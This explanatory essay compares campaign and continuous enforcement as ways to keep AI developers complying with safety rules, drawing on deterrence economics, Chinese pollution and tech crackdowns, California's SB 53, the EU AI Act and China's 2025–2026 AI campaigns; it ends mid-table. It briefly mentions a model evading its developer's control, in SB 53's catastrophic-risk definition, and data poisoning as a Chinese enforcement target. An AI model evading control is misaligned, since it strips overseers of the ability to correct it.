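# Campaign or continuous enforcement: which keeps AI developers complying with safety rules

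## What campaign and continuous enforcement are

Regulators must decide how to spread their inspections and penalties over time. In campaign enforcement, they concentrate the work in a short, strong burst between longer periods of weak enforcement. In continuous enforcement, they inspect and penalize at a steady level, with no announced start or end. Governments have long used both against polluters, unsafe employers and criminals, and they now face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI) developers.

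Under campaign enforcement, a regulator might announce a four-month crackdown every spring. Officials check whether an AI developer has registered its models, order faulty products out of the app stores and publish the names of violators. They rarely visit during the other eight months. Under continuous enforcement, an inspector may visit in any week, ask for the test records of the latest model and fine the company if it has none, though in most weeks no inspector comes. Both regimes may well take the same number of staff hours, but they differ in when the company has reason to worry and whether it knows the dates in advance.

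### The two styles

The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij (2016), in *The Campaign Enforcement Style*, describes a pattern that developed in Chinese regulation over three decades. During long lax periods, officials inspect little and punish weakly, and the regulated firms strongly influence them. A short coercive period follows, with many inspections and tough sanctions. Central authorities then watch the local enforcers, and the firms lose much of their influence. Politicians control the timing and pick conspicuous targets, sometimes after a scandal. Van Rooij adds that Western law enforcement also uses campaigns.

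Van Rooij's definition of a campaign includes the lax months. A regulator that inspects steadily all year and adds extra visits in spring is not running a campaign in this sense, because the companies it regulates never get a long stretch of weak enforcement. Chinese scholars similarly distinguish "campaign-style" governance (*yundongshi zhili*) from "routine" governance (*changtai zhili*). Feng's *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* reviews that debate.

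Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, use the term "regularised campaign" for a campaign that a government wages in waves at irregular intervals, so that companies expect another. They study China's central environmental inspections, in which teams from the central government spend about a month in each province checking how local officials enforce pollution law. The teams covered all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China in 2016 and 2017, and another round ran from 2019 to 2022.

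Enforcement is continuous when the rate of inspections and the regulator's readiness to punish stay about the same from month to month. A regulator can do this without keeping an inspector always on the premises, for example by visiting each company twice a year on dates drawn at random.

### Timing, intensity, predictability and publicity

People who compare the two styles often fail to distinguish four features. Timing is how the regulator spreads its effort over the calendar. Intensity is how often it inspects and how hard it punishes while it is active. Predictability is how well a company can foresee an inspection, and publicity is how much the regulator tells everyone else.

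A table that Shen circulated with the published version of the paper shows how easily duration, intensity and visibility are conflated. It rates ordinary institutions as continuous but "typically, low to moderate" in intensity, and campaigns as high, and it puts intensity and visibility in a single column. That suits the Chinese inspections, which were both forceful and well publicized. But continuous enforcement can also be intense, and a regulator can be harsh without publicity.

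Either style of enforcement can be predictable or unpredictable. The annual crackdown on the imaginary developer is a campaign, but the company knows when to expect it. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* describes drives against corrupt officials that begin without warning. The environmental inspections fell in between. Once a team had arrived in a province, everybody knew it was there, but it visited cities in secret and did not announce its visits to individual plants.

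The central teams' findings had to appear on provincial websites and in the news. Since 2013 the Chinese environment ministry has also run automatic monitors on the smokestacks of large plants, and provincial government websites publish the hourly readings in real time. The plants were therefore measured continuously and publicly but, as the figures below suggest, punished fairly rarely. By contrast, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large AI developers to report serious incidents all year round but exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals.

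Because regimes mix these features freely, a successful campaign does not by itself show that concentrating enforcement in a short period caused its success. Heavier fines, surprise or bad press might have produced the same result on a steady schedule.

### When compliance pays

The economics of deterrence starts from one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator detects a violation, *f* the penalty and *b* what the company saves by violating. A company that cares only about money, and is neutral towards risk, complies when

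*p* × *f* > *b*.

If the regulator catches one violation in four, a deterrent penalty has to exceed four times what the developer saves by breaking the rule, so legal ceilings on fines matter. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. At a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected cost of a violation is at most $250,000, and a developer that saves more than that can expect to gain by breaking the rule. The European Union's ceiling rises with the size of the company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives it as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, so the expected cost at the same chance of detection is up to €75 million.

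The penalty also includes more than the fine. China's central inspectors typically fined a violating firm and also made it halt production or treat its pollution. For an AI developer, *f* might include a blocked product launch or customers lost because they saw its name on a violator list, an official publication that names companies or products in breach.

The inequality also shows how the timing of enforcement affects compliance. Suppose the penalty is $1 million, a violation lasts a month, and the regulator catches 30% of violations in each of four campaign months and 3% in each of the other eight. A regulator that spread the same total evenly over the year would catch 12% every month. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

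| What the company saves per month by violating | Months of compliance under the campaign | Months of compliance under steady inspection |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 12 | 12 |
| $100,000 | 4 | 12 |
| $200,000 | 4 | 0 |

Steady inspection does better in the middle row, because an expected penalty of $120,000 is just enough to deter the violation in every month. In the bottom row that penalty is never enough, so steady inspection deters nothing, while the campaign still deters violations in four months. Which style works better therefore depends on how tempting the violation is and how much enforcement the regulator can afford. These results also assume that the company knows which months fall in the campaign. If it had to decide before finding out, it would face an average chance of 12% in every month under either style and would behave the same way under both.

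### Monitoring, capture and gaming

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2007) defines public enforcement as the use of government agents both to detect violators and to sanction them. A company loses nothing if its violation is detected but not punished, so it helps to split *p* into the chance that the regulator learns of a violation and the chance that it then punishes the company. Continuous monitoring, the constant collection of data on a company's conduct, raises only the first chance, while continuous enforcement has to keep both high.

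Regulators can monitor continuously yet issue few penalties, as they did with China's smokestacks. The ministry put monitors on around 30,000 plants, required outside contractors to install them and had cameras pointed at the equipment. Local environmental bureaus had discretion over how to respond to the readings. In a sample from six heavy industries, Shen and colleagues counted an average of about 109 violations of the daily limits per firm per year between 2014 and 2018. The bureaus punished firms in 29% of firm-years between 2015 and 2018, issuing about two penalties in each. That is roughly one penalty for every 190 recorded violations. The ratio is crude, since one penalty may cover many violations, the two sets of records span slightly different years, and a minority of very heavy polluters pulls the average up. Still, the monitor alone gave a plant manager little to fear.

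AI regulators could end up in the same position. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. This is a form of monitoring, and it becomes enforcement only if the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the penalties, is willing to bring a case. The EU's formal requests for information are also a means of detection. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, sent its first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

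A regulator may know of a violation and not act because of regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the term there. Shen and colleagues define capture broadly, as any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, define it more narrowly, requiring that regulation turn repeatedly from the public interest towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

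The chilli-sauce maker Laoganma is a large taxpayer in the city of Guiyang. To attract its plant, the local government took over the company's responsibility for pollution control, paid for it from public funds and signed a contract that restricted enforcement by the local environmental bureau. Residents complained about greasy fumes for years. This is plainly capture on the broad definition, but it is less clear on the narrow one, because the city seems to have courted the company at least as much as the company tried to influence the city. Whichever definition applies, the arrangement weakened deterrence by pushing the chance of punishment close to zero for one firm, while its smaller neighbours still faced the ordinary risk. The published version of the study, by Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025), reports the same pattern across firms before the central inspections, when those with more economic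 influence violated more standards and received fewer penalties.

Gaming lowers the other half of *p*. A company games a rule when it complies only where or when somebody is measuring. A plant might switch off its monitor on a high-pollution day, for example. Shen and colleagues cite a comparison of the automatic readings with on-site checks that found no significant manipulation, but they note that the comparison could not rule out this trick. An AI developer could similarly remove a non-compliant feature for the four months of a crackdown and restore it afterwards, so the regulator would find the product compliant each time it checked.

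Both problems make official tallies hard to interpret. After the first round of central inspections, Chinese state media reported about 29,000 companies punished, 1.43 billion yuan in fines and 1,527 people detained. These figures record what the inspectors did, but not the share of plants within the limits before or after. A high count may mean that inspectors were diligent or that violations were widespread. If the count falls the next year, companies may have reformed or the inspectors may have left. Tallies of AI products removed are ambiguous in the same way. To measure compliance, someone has to observe a sample of companies chosen without regard to whether the regulator already suspected them.

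### What AI developers have to comply with

Safety compliance for AI developers covers registering models with the authorities, testing and documenting them, securing them against theft or tampering, reporting incidents, and following a published safety framework. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's duties are listed in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. California's are listed in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

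| Duty | EU, models with "systemic risk" | California, large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Notify the Commission | None in SB 53 |
| Testing | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests | Assess catastrophic risk under the developer's own framework and publish a summary |
| Documentation | Technical documentation and a public summary of training content | A public transparency report with each new model |
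| Incident reports | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical incidents within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Security | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | Describe in the framework how the developer secures unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Safety framework | An approved code of practice can serve to show compliance | Write, publish and follow one |

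A regulator can check some of these from a desk, such as whether a company has published a framework or filed a notification. Checking whether it followed the framework, or guards its weights properly, takes records, interviews or a visit. Testing is also hard to check because AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. An inspector can therefore establish that a test took place more easily than that it was good enough.

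The European and Californian duties for the largest models extend to severe harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Chinese duties focus more on content and labelling. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, requires public chatbots and similar services to register and pass a security assessment that mostly concerns prohibited content. It also requires labels on AI-generated material. The CAC's campaigns against AI companies in 2025 and 2026 are the closest this industry has come to a direct test of campaign enforcement, but officials can spot a missing label by opening an app. Success in getting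 videos labelled is therefore weak evidence that a similar campaign would make a developer test for weapons risks, or keep its model weights secure after the officials leave.

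## The case for campaigns

Defenders of campaigns argue that regulators are short of staff and often depend on local officials who would rather leave a big taxpayer alone. Such regulators cannot enforce rules strictly everywhere all year, but they can gather their staff for a few months, with backing from the top of government, and make an effort that companies take seriously.

### Scarce staff, local protection and political signals

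In 1990 Wang Huning, who then taught at Fudan University and later joined China's top leadership, argued that the state used campaigns because it had few resources for governing a vast society, and that officials' personal preferences had little to do with it. Feng notes that Chang Jiwen, of the State Council's Development Research Center, made much the same argument about pollution in 2017. A campaign eases the shortage because several agencies lend staff, equipment and money to one task for a limited time.

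Regulators can be severely short of staff. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote in a Bloomberg Opinion column that China's antitrust authority had fewer than 50 employees in Beijing, against more than 800 officials at the European Commission and almost 1,100 in Washington. With so few staff, the authority cannot watch every large company in China, but it can investigate a few of them thoroughly.

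More staff would not have helped in Guiyang, where the city had signed a contract restricting enforcement against a local chilli-sauce maker. Defenders of campaigns would send in people who do not depend on the city's taxes. Shen and colleagues found that the compliance gap between influential firms and the rest narrowed significantly once central inspections became regular, though that result concerns regular campaigns, not a single one.

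Campaigns also signal political priorities. A local official in China is responsible for growth and jobs as well as pollution, and cannot give them all equal weight. When Beijing launches a campaign, the official learns which goal takes priority that year. Companies learn it too. In 2013 the antitrust agency was investigating nine infant-formula makers, and it exposed Biostime, which had resisted the most, to critical coverage on state television. By Zhang's account, Biostime lost over a third of its market value within a week. It soon offered to cut its prices.

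### The 11th Five-Year Plan

Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015) built these arguments into a model in *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance*. They start from "decoupling", in which officials and firms accept a rule on paper but carry on as before. A campaign can bring practice back into line in two ways. The first is resource mobilisation, in which higher authorities give local enforcers means and incentives they lacked. The second is power redistribution, in which higher authorities set up a clear chain of political command so that enforcers know whose orders take priority.

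Liu and colleagues studied the energy-saving and emission-reduction policy in China's 11th Five-Year Plan, which ran from 2006 to 2010. They concluded that the campaign style can improve compliance, but only if the campaign resolves the conflict between what is efficient for local officials and firms and what they must do to appear legitimate. It does this by offering incentives and making the hierarchy clear. A burst of inspections that left the incentives and hierarchy unchanged would not meet this condition.

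Van Aken (2015) replied in the same journal with *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. He accepted that more resources and harsher punishments change how officials weigh their personal risks, but doubted that their conduct had changed as much as Liu and colleagues believed, because the study relied on self-reports from the people in charge of the policy. Van Aken had sat in on performance audits in the city of Chongqing, where he observed what he called "negotiated grading". No district there received an "incomplete" rating, the equivalent of a fail, for its energy savings in the five years from 2007, although the city's own data show at least 17 occasions on which a district could have received one. Officials blamed poor data collection or defended the adjustments as reasonable allowances for hardship.

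He also thought the study had left out the most important mechanism, the yearly performance targets. The central government grades firms, officials and whole levels of government out of 100, and the scores affect bonuses, promotions and punishments. Some targets carry a veto, which means officials must meet them. "Hard" targets, which matter greatly for careers, rank below these, and ordinary targets rank last.

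Van Aken agreed that the policy had been remarkably successful across the provinces, though some did much better than others. The dispute is mainly about why it worked, which matters for choosing between campaigns and continuous enforcement. Van Aken treats the grading tables as an important part of the campaign, but a government could grade its officials every year without any crackdown. The plan also lasted five years, which is long for a campaign. The case is stronger evidence that pressure from the centre changes local behaviour than it is that the pressure must come in short, intense periods.

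### Random crackdowns

Economists have another argument for concentrating enforcement, one that does not depend on weak local officials. Some criminologists had defended police crackdowns on the grounds that people keep overestimating their risk of being caught after the police leave. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) that crackdowns can reduce crime even if everybody knows the true odds of being caught. In their model, the police arbitrarily single out a group no more prone to crime than any other, and its members know about the extra policing before they decide whether to offend.

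They illustrate the idea with 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and half would unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If they check at random, everyone faces a one-in-two chance of being checked, and all 50 of the tempted citizens offend. If the police instead announce that they will check all 50 citizens with brown eyes and nobody else, no brown-eyed citizen offends. About 25 of the other 50 do, so crime halves with the same number of checks.

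The same thing happens with fines. Suppose each of 100 companies saves $10 million by breaking a rule, and the fine is $50 million. By the inequality *p* × *f* > *b*, a company complies only if its chance of detection exceeds 20%. The regulator can inspect five companies, and an inspection uncovers any violation.

| Where the regulator sends its five inspections | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Companies deterred |
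|---|---|---|---|
| At random among all 100 companies | 5% | $2.5 million | 0 |
| At random among 24 named companies | 20.8% | $10.4 million | 24 |

With exactly 25 companies on the list, the expected fine would only equal the saving, so the regulator has to list slightly fewer. It could instead enforce at a little over 20% for a little under three months and not at all for the rest of the year. Either way, it gets about a quarter of the possible compliance from a budget that would otherwise have achieved none.

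This result depends on several assumptions. The companies must know that they are on the list, or each would face only the average chance of 5% and would violate. Companies must also be unable to leave the targeted group, just as the citizens cannot change their eye colour. This condition is hard to meet when a crackdown has known dates, because a developer that wants to skip a safety test before releasing a model can schedule the release for a month without a crackdown. The regulator must also keep its word and go on inspecting 24 companies that it expects to find compliant while leaving alone 76 that it knows are violating, which few politicians would want to defend after an accident.

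The example also holds inspection capacity and penalties fixed. With a fine above $200 million, a 5% chance of inspection would deter every company. A $50 million fine would also deter them all if the regulator could inspect more than 20 of the 100 companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so inspecting that share of them may be affordable.

The conclusion can change when companies gain different amounts from violating. In the general model, *F*(*x*) is the share of people who gain no more than *x* from the offence. With *p* and *f* as before, the share of a group that offends is

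1 − *F*(*p* × *f*).

Whether treating groups differently deters more companies depends on the shape of this curve. If gains are spread evenly between zero and $20 million, the two policies deter the same share. Uniform enforcement, with its expected fine of $2.5 million, deters the 12.5% of companies that gain less than that. Concentrating enforcement on a quarter of companies deters the half of that quarter that gain less than $10 million, which is also 12.5% of the total.

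If many companies gain little from breaking the rules, uniform enforcement can deter more of them than a crackdown. Suppose that 50 companies save $2 million each and the other 50 save $10 million. A 5% chance of detection at every company now deters the first 50, whereas the crackdown on 24 deters only 24. The regulator can do slightly better by mixing the two. It keeps the chance of detection just above 4% for 94 companies, which deters those with small gains, and raises it to just over 20% for the other six. On average this deters 53. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that a regulator never needs more than two levels of intensity. The lower level is often above zero, so for many distributions of gains the best policy is a steady minimum of enforcement plus a crackdown. Their theory therefore does not, in general, justify the long lax periods of the Chinese pattern.

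They tested the theory on speeding in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. Police there announced in advance that they would monitor a stretch of motorway during a six-hour window, but hid the radar. On the two main motorways, a driver's estimated chance of being monitored was 20% to 24% during an announced control and between 1% and 2% otherwise. When the police could issue many more tickets from 2002, they announced more controls and kept the intensity of each about the same, as the theory predicts.

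Announcements cut the share of drivers who were speeding by only 5% to 19% on the two main roads, depending on the road and the statistical method, so more than four in five of those who would have sped still did. Speeding did not fall on other roads on the same days, so the announcements had no wider warning effect. The police were also limited by how many tickets they could issue, not by radar time. Checking a law-abiding driver took them almost no effort, while an AI regulator uses staff time on every developer it inspects, even compliant ones. No road in the data received the same total effort spread evenly, so the study is better evidence for the theory's account of how police allocate their effort than for the claim that crackdowns work better than even coverage.

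### Blunt closures

In February 2015 China's environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, a city in Shandong province, after inspectors had found major violations at 13 of its 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 large factories to stop production. Officials cut off electricity to an entire industrial park at midnight. They closed companies that regulators had already verified as compliant, and in the following weeks they ordered 412 more factories to reduce output. Fine-particle pollution fell by 25% between January and May. A senior official later estimated that the campaign had eliminated 60,000 jobs and caused defaults on 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) of business loans.

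In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, van der Kamp calls this "blunt force" regulation. Officials apply the same restrictions to violators and compliant firms, use highly coercive means such as demolition, and act suddenly without explaining their choice of targets. She found that between 2010 and 2015 officials in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities had forced factories to halt or reduce production. These measures lowered pollution more than conventional regulation did, but they did so by stopping production, which does not teach factory managers to comply.

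Indiscriminate closure also undermines the incentive on which the crackdown model depends. Let *q* be the chance that a compliant company suffers the same penalty as a violator. The company now complies only when

(*p* − *q*) × *f* > *b*.

If officials shut every factory in a district, *p* equals *q*, so the left side is zero and no penalty is large enough to make compliance pay. Smaller errors also weaken the incentive to comply. In the example with the $50 million fine, if a regulator penalises 20.8% of violators and wrongly penalises 5% of compliant companies, the net expected penalty is only $7.9 million, less than the $10 million saving. Van der Kamp met a factory owner who reasoned this way in a southern Chinese county where a crackdown had destroyed most of the waste-recycling industry. When officials urged him to move his surviving factory into a cleaner industrial park, he refused,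 asking, "will that really make me clean enough?"

Van der Kamp rejects scarce resources as the main explanation for these campaigns. The Chinese state collects more than 20% of GDP in revenue, has steadily added environmental staff and has smokestack monitors. In her view, the central government lacks control over its local officials. It cannot easily tell whether they are policing emissions honestly at hundreds of plants, but it can easily check whether the plants are running. If she is right, the argument from scarce staff is weak for Chinese pollution control, though it may still hold for a small antitrust office. The argument from local protection would then be stronger, though the protective officials keep their jobs and pollution can return when the central government stops checking.

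A defender can reply that campaigns need not be blunt. Hebei province created a "positive list" of companies and projects that officials may not close, restrict or even inspect during emergency pollution drives. The list had 1,640 entries by late 2019. Its entry conditions include meeting emission standards, and the province revises it every six months. In the inequality, Hebei was trying to bring *q* down to zero. *Does Public Enforcement Work in Weak Investor Protection Countries?* (Ke and Zhang, 2021) studied an earlier campaign that took more care from the start. In 2007 Chinese securities regulators set out to enforce a 2002 corporate governance code. They gave firms a detailed checklist and had them identify their own problems before any inspector arrived, and those problems were disclosed and corrected transparently.

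Critics in China accept part of this reply. Qi Fanhua, a professor of public administration at Renmin University, objects that punishing the same violation more harshly during a campaign is unfair and weakens the authority of the law. But he considers an immediate ban on campaigns impossible. He would keep them for sudden emergencies such as floods and epidemics, and handle lasting problems such as pollution and food safety through routine enforcement. Most of an AI developer's safety duties recur with every model, so under Qi's division they would be enforced routinely.

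### The technology crackdown

The best-known recent campaign targeted China's technology companies between 2020 and 2022. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, traces it to years of lax regulation. China's leaders wanted the sector to grow, the companies lobbied effectively, and regulators were slow to report bad news to their superiors. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant, publicly attacked China's financial regulation. Regulators took the matter to the country's top leaders, and 48 hours before trading was due to start, the authorities halted Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the world's largest.

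Other agencies quickly joined in. On Christmas Eve the antitrust authority announced an investigation into Alibaba, Ant's e-commerce affiliate, and within four months it fined the company almost $2.8 billion. Such large cases had previously taken years. Regulators then summoned 34 technology firms and gave them a month to end exclusionary practices, and all 34 publicly promised to obey. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its New York listing, and ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app.

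The speed impressed even sceptics. Zhang credits the campaign with strengthening the regulators and giving merchants, drivers and other users more bargaining power against the platforms. She is less sure that it will bring lasting change, and the 34 public promises are not evidence that companies complied. The crackdown also worked quite differently from the one in the economists' model. Belgian drivers knew about the radar before they chose their speed, whereas Ant learned that its listing was off only when the listing was nearly complete. Many of the stricter rules came after the first sanctions, so companies could not adjust their conduct to them in advance.

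Zhang's main legal objection is that Chinese courts rarely review what the agencies do, so nothing stops an agency from over-enforcing once the leadership has called for action. Wang and Wang describe similar damage from China's campaign against organised crime, including "serious procedural injustices". Defenders of campaigns can answer that the fault lies with the legal system, not with campaigns themselves. Zhang herself notes that American and European regulators also organise enforcement drives, but that courts, scholars and the press scrutinise them. The defenders' answer seems right but incomplete, because companies can use appeals to delay enforcement, and much of the Chinese campaign's force came from its speed.

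The harm to investment is harder to measure. *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Project Syndicate's 2024 interview with Zhang, puts technology firms' losses at more than $1 trillion in market value. Some of that may be monopoly profit that investors no longer expected, and reducing such profits is a legitimate aim of antitrust policy. But Zhang had become more critical of the crackdown by then. She saw "few, if any, positive outcomes" and thought it had entrenched the dominant companies and driven capital out of consumer technology. She thought the authorities should have restrained those companies' acquisitions much earlier, which is an argument for continuous enforcement.

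Chinese innovation survived the crackdown. In Sinica's *The Platform State*, a podcast recorded in the summer of 2026, Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang point out that private firms dominate China's fastest-growing industries, from electric vehicles to humanoid robots. They attribute this to the state nurturing competing companies instead of running them. The crackdown therefore seems to have hurt mainly the consumer internet rather than technology as a whole, although nobody can observe how much investment China would have attracted without it.

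Zhang and Yang also describe Beijing's regulation of generative AI as light. Two years earlier, Zhang had warned that a lax approach to AI could lead to the next regulatory crisis, because Chinese regulators tend to wait until a problem is serious before acting. In 2025 and 2026, the CAC ran campaigns against AI companies over narrower problems, without waiting for a crisis on the scale of Ant's.

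## China's campaigns against AI companies, 2025 and 2026

The CAC's campaigns enforce the security assessment, registration and labelling duties that apply to public AI services all year. In a campaign, officials spend a few months checking compliance with these duties and looking for many kinds of content offences, and the CAC publishes totals for the work. Judging what the campaigns achieve requires knowing what the duties achieve without them.

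### Filing and labelling

Chinese rules set out two procedures, and English-language reports often call both "registration". Filing (*bei'an*) is for services built on a company's own model. The provider must pass a security assessment and complete the filing before launch (The Next Web, *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*, 2026). Registration (*dengji*) is for apps that only call a model someone else has already filed, and local cyberspace offices handle it.

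Both procedures apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The CAC used that category for recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and for deepfake tools in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of AI rules by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026). The general measures on generative AI followed in August 2023.

An app already running must show the name of its model and the filing or registration number, either prominently in the app or on its product page. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, repeats this duty. An app-store employee can see at once whether the number is there and compare it with the published list, but the number doesn't show how the model behaves.

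The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the labelling duty in its present form and took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. If users can download or copy the material, the exported file must carry the visible label too. Anyone can see when the visible label is missing, but checking for the metadata label takes software.

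### Three months in 2025

Companies had warning of the first AI campaign, because the CAC announced in February 2025 that AI misuse would be a central focus of that year's Qinglang ("clear and bright") operation, an annual series of online clean-ups (China Daily, 2025). The campaign began on 30 April and ran for three months in two phases. According to China Daily, the first phase concentrated on illegal AI applications and labelling, and the second on impersonation, rumours, false information and pornography. A translation of the notice in the National Law Review lists six problems for the first phase and adds paid posters, known in China as the "internet water army", to the second.

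On 20 June the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products since April. The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, a Xinhua dispatch, mentions mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), web applications and AI agents. Authorities also removed more than 960,000 items of content and closed more than 3,700 accounts.

Much of this work may have taken place in Shanghai. Eight days earlier, TechNode (2025) had reported 820,000 posts removed, 1,400 accounts penalised and about 2,700 AI agents taken down in the city. If the city and the national regulator counted in the same way, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the posts and three-quarters of the products. The city's regulator had told three very large platforms, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, to do the removals. A national total that depends so heavily on a few platforms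 is a poor guide to how AI companies behave across China.

TechNode puts Shanghai's totals at 82 large models and 87 applications, so most of the 2,700 agents that officials removed must have been smaller products, such as chatbot characters hosted on a platform. Officials did act against some companies for skipping the standing procedures. The Next Web reports that Shanghai penalised three AI applications that had launched without completing the required process, and that Zhejiang province ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a security assessment.

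The detailed labelling rules took effect a month after the campaign was due to end, so in 2025 officials were partly preparing companies for a duty they could fully enforce only later. The CAC also planned to use the second phase to build a technical monitoring system and standardise its penalties, both of which would be useful for continuous enforcement.

### Four months in 2026

The CAC acted on labels before the next spring. TechNode (2026) reported in February 2026 that regulators had penalised 13,421 accounts and taken down over 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI material.

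The second large campaign began on 30 April 2026, the same date as the previous year's, and was planned to last four months. According to the official announcement, carried in Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), it targeted the familiar content offences and added checks on registration, safety review and training data. It was a fairly predictable example of a regularised campaign, as defined earlier.

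The notice set seven targets for each phase. Five of the first-phase targets concern how companies build, release or host models. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* translates the targets for every phase in full.

| First-phase target | Failings that officials were to look for |
|---|---|
| Unregistered models | Offering a service that requires filing without having completed it |
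| Weak safety review | Models without built-in safeguards; filters that let illegal or harmful output through |
| Training data | Illegal or harmful material in the data; unauthorised use of text, images, audio or video |
| Labelling | Missing or non-standard visible labels; missing metadata labels; failure to recognise labels from other platforms |
| Open-source model management | No identity checks in open-source communities; no review of uploaded datasets and code; slow response to high-risk models |

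The other two targets were data poisoning, which means planting false material so that models repeat it, and illegal uses of AI such as cyberattacks and unauthorised face-swapping. None of the 14 targets mentions biological or chemical weapons, or the loss of human control over a model.

Companies can also judge their compliance with some targets more easily than with others. A developer knows whether it has filed its model, but it cannot easily know whether officials will consider its filters "insufficient" or its training data too thin, because the notice sets no threshold for either. Vague standards weaken deterrence as the blunt factory closures did, because a careful company may still be penalised. They may also lead it to block more harmless content than the rules require.

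The campaign then ran through five steps.

1. **Notice.** The CAC published the targets and made local cyberspace offices responsible for the companies in their areas.
2. **Self-inspection.** Local offices had websites and platforms look for their own violations and correct them. A company could therefore fix a problem before an official found it.
3. **Local checks.** Each region chose its own methods. Beijing combined the platforms' self-checks with regular patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips. Zhejiang examined models' review capacity and training data and had companies run frequent regression tests, which show whether a change has broken something that used to work. Guangdong used on-site supervision and summoned companies for warnings. The CAC also opened a special channel for public complaints.
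4. **Sanctions.** Officials took apps out of stores, closed or restricted accounts and ordered corrections. Companies that refused to correct violations could face fines or closure.
5. **Published results.** The CAC released totals for each phase, and in September it added a list of typical cases.

The first results came on 6 July. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which reprints the CAC's statement, authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, delisted over 1,300 AI goods and removed nine open-source datasets. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes the products as "removed" rather than "dealt with". The Chinese word, *chuzhi*, can also cover a warning or an order to correct a fault, so the number of products removed may be well below 14,000.

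The second phase shifted from AI products to how people used them. It covered rumours, violent and vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors, and "digital garbage", the notice's term for low-grade content such as AI remakes that distort classic novels. The CAC published the results on 2 September.

| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of results | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
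| AI products, websites or apps dealt with | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | over 3,700 | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |

The September figures must cover only the second phase, because a running total could not have fallen from 14,000 products to 2,400. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) nevertheless presents the figures as results of the nationwide campaign.

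Enforcement continued into the autumn. The OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, records a separate four-month campaign that was under way in July. On 6 November, China News Service's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) reported strict action against people who use AI to impersonate public figures. The CAC had already targeted impersonation in the second phase of both large campaigns and again in February 2026, so the problem had persisted through several rounds of enforcement, though it may have shrunk.

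Campaigns are so frequent that the social media platforms that host AI content get few quiet months. This is quite different from van Rooij's pattern, in which long lax periods separate the crackdowns. Developers may get more quiet months, because the CAC has described concentrated checks of training data and open-source models only in the first phase of the 2026 campaign, which lasted about ten weeks.

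### Large developers, small apps and user accounts

The July statement credits five well-known companies with changes: Huawei, which runs a large app store; Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models; and the model developers Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek.

| Company | Change reported by the CAC |
|---|---|
| Huawei | Added a special review of filing and labelling for generative AI apps in its store |
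| Alibaba | Improved digital fingerprint matching and keyword blocking to identify illegal content more accurately |
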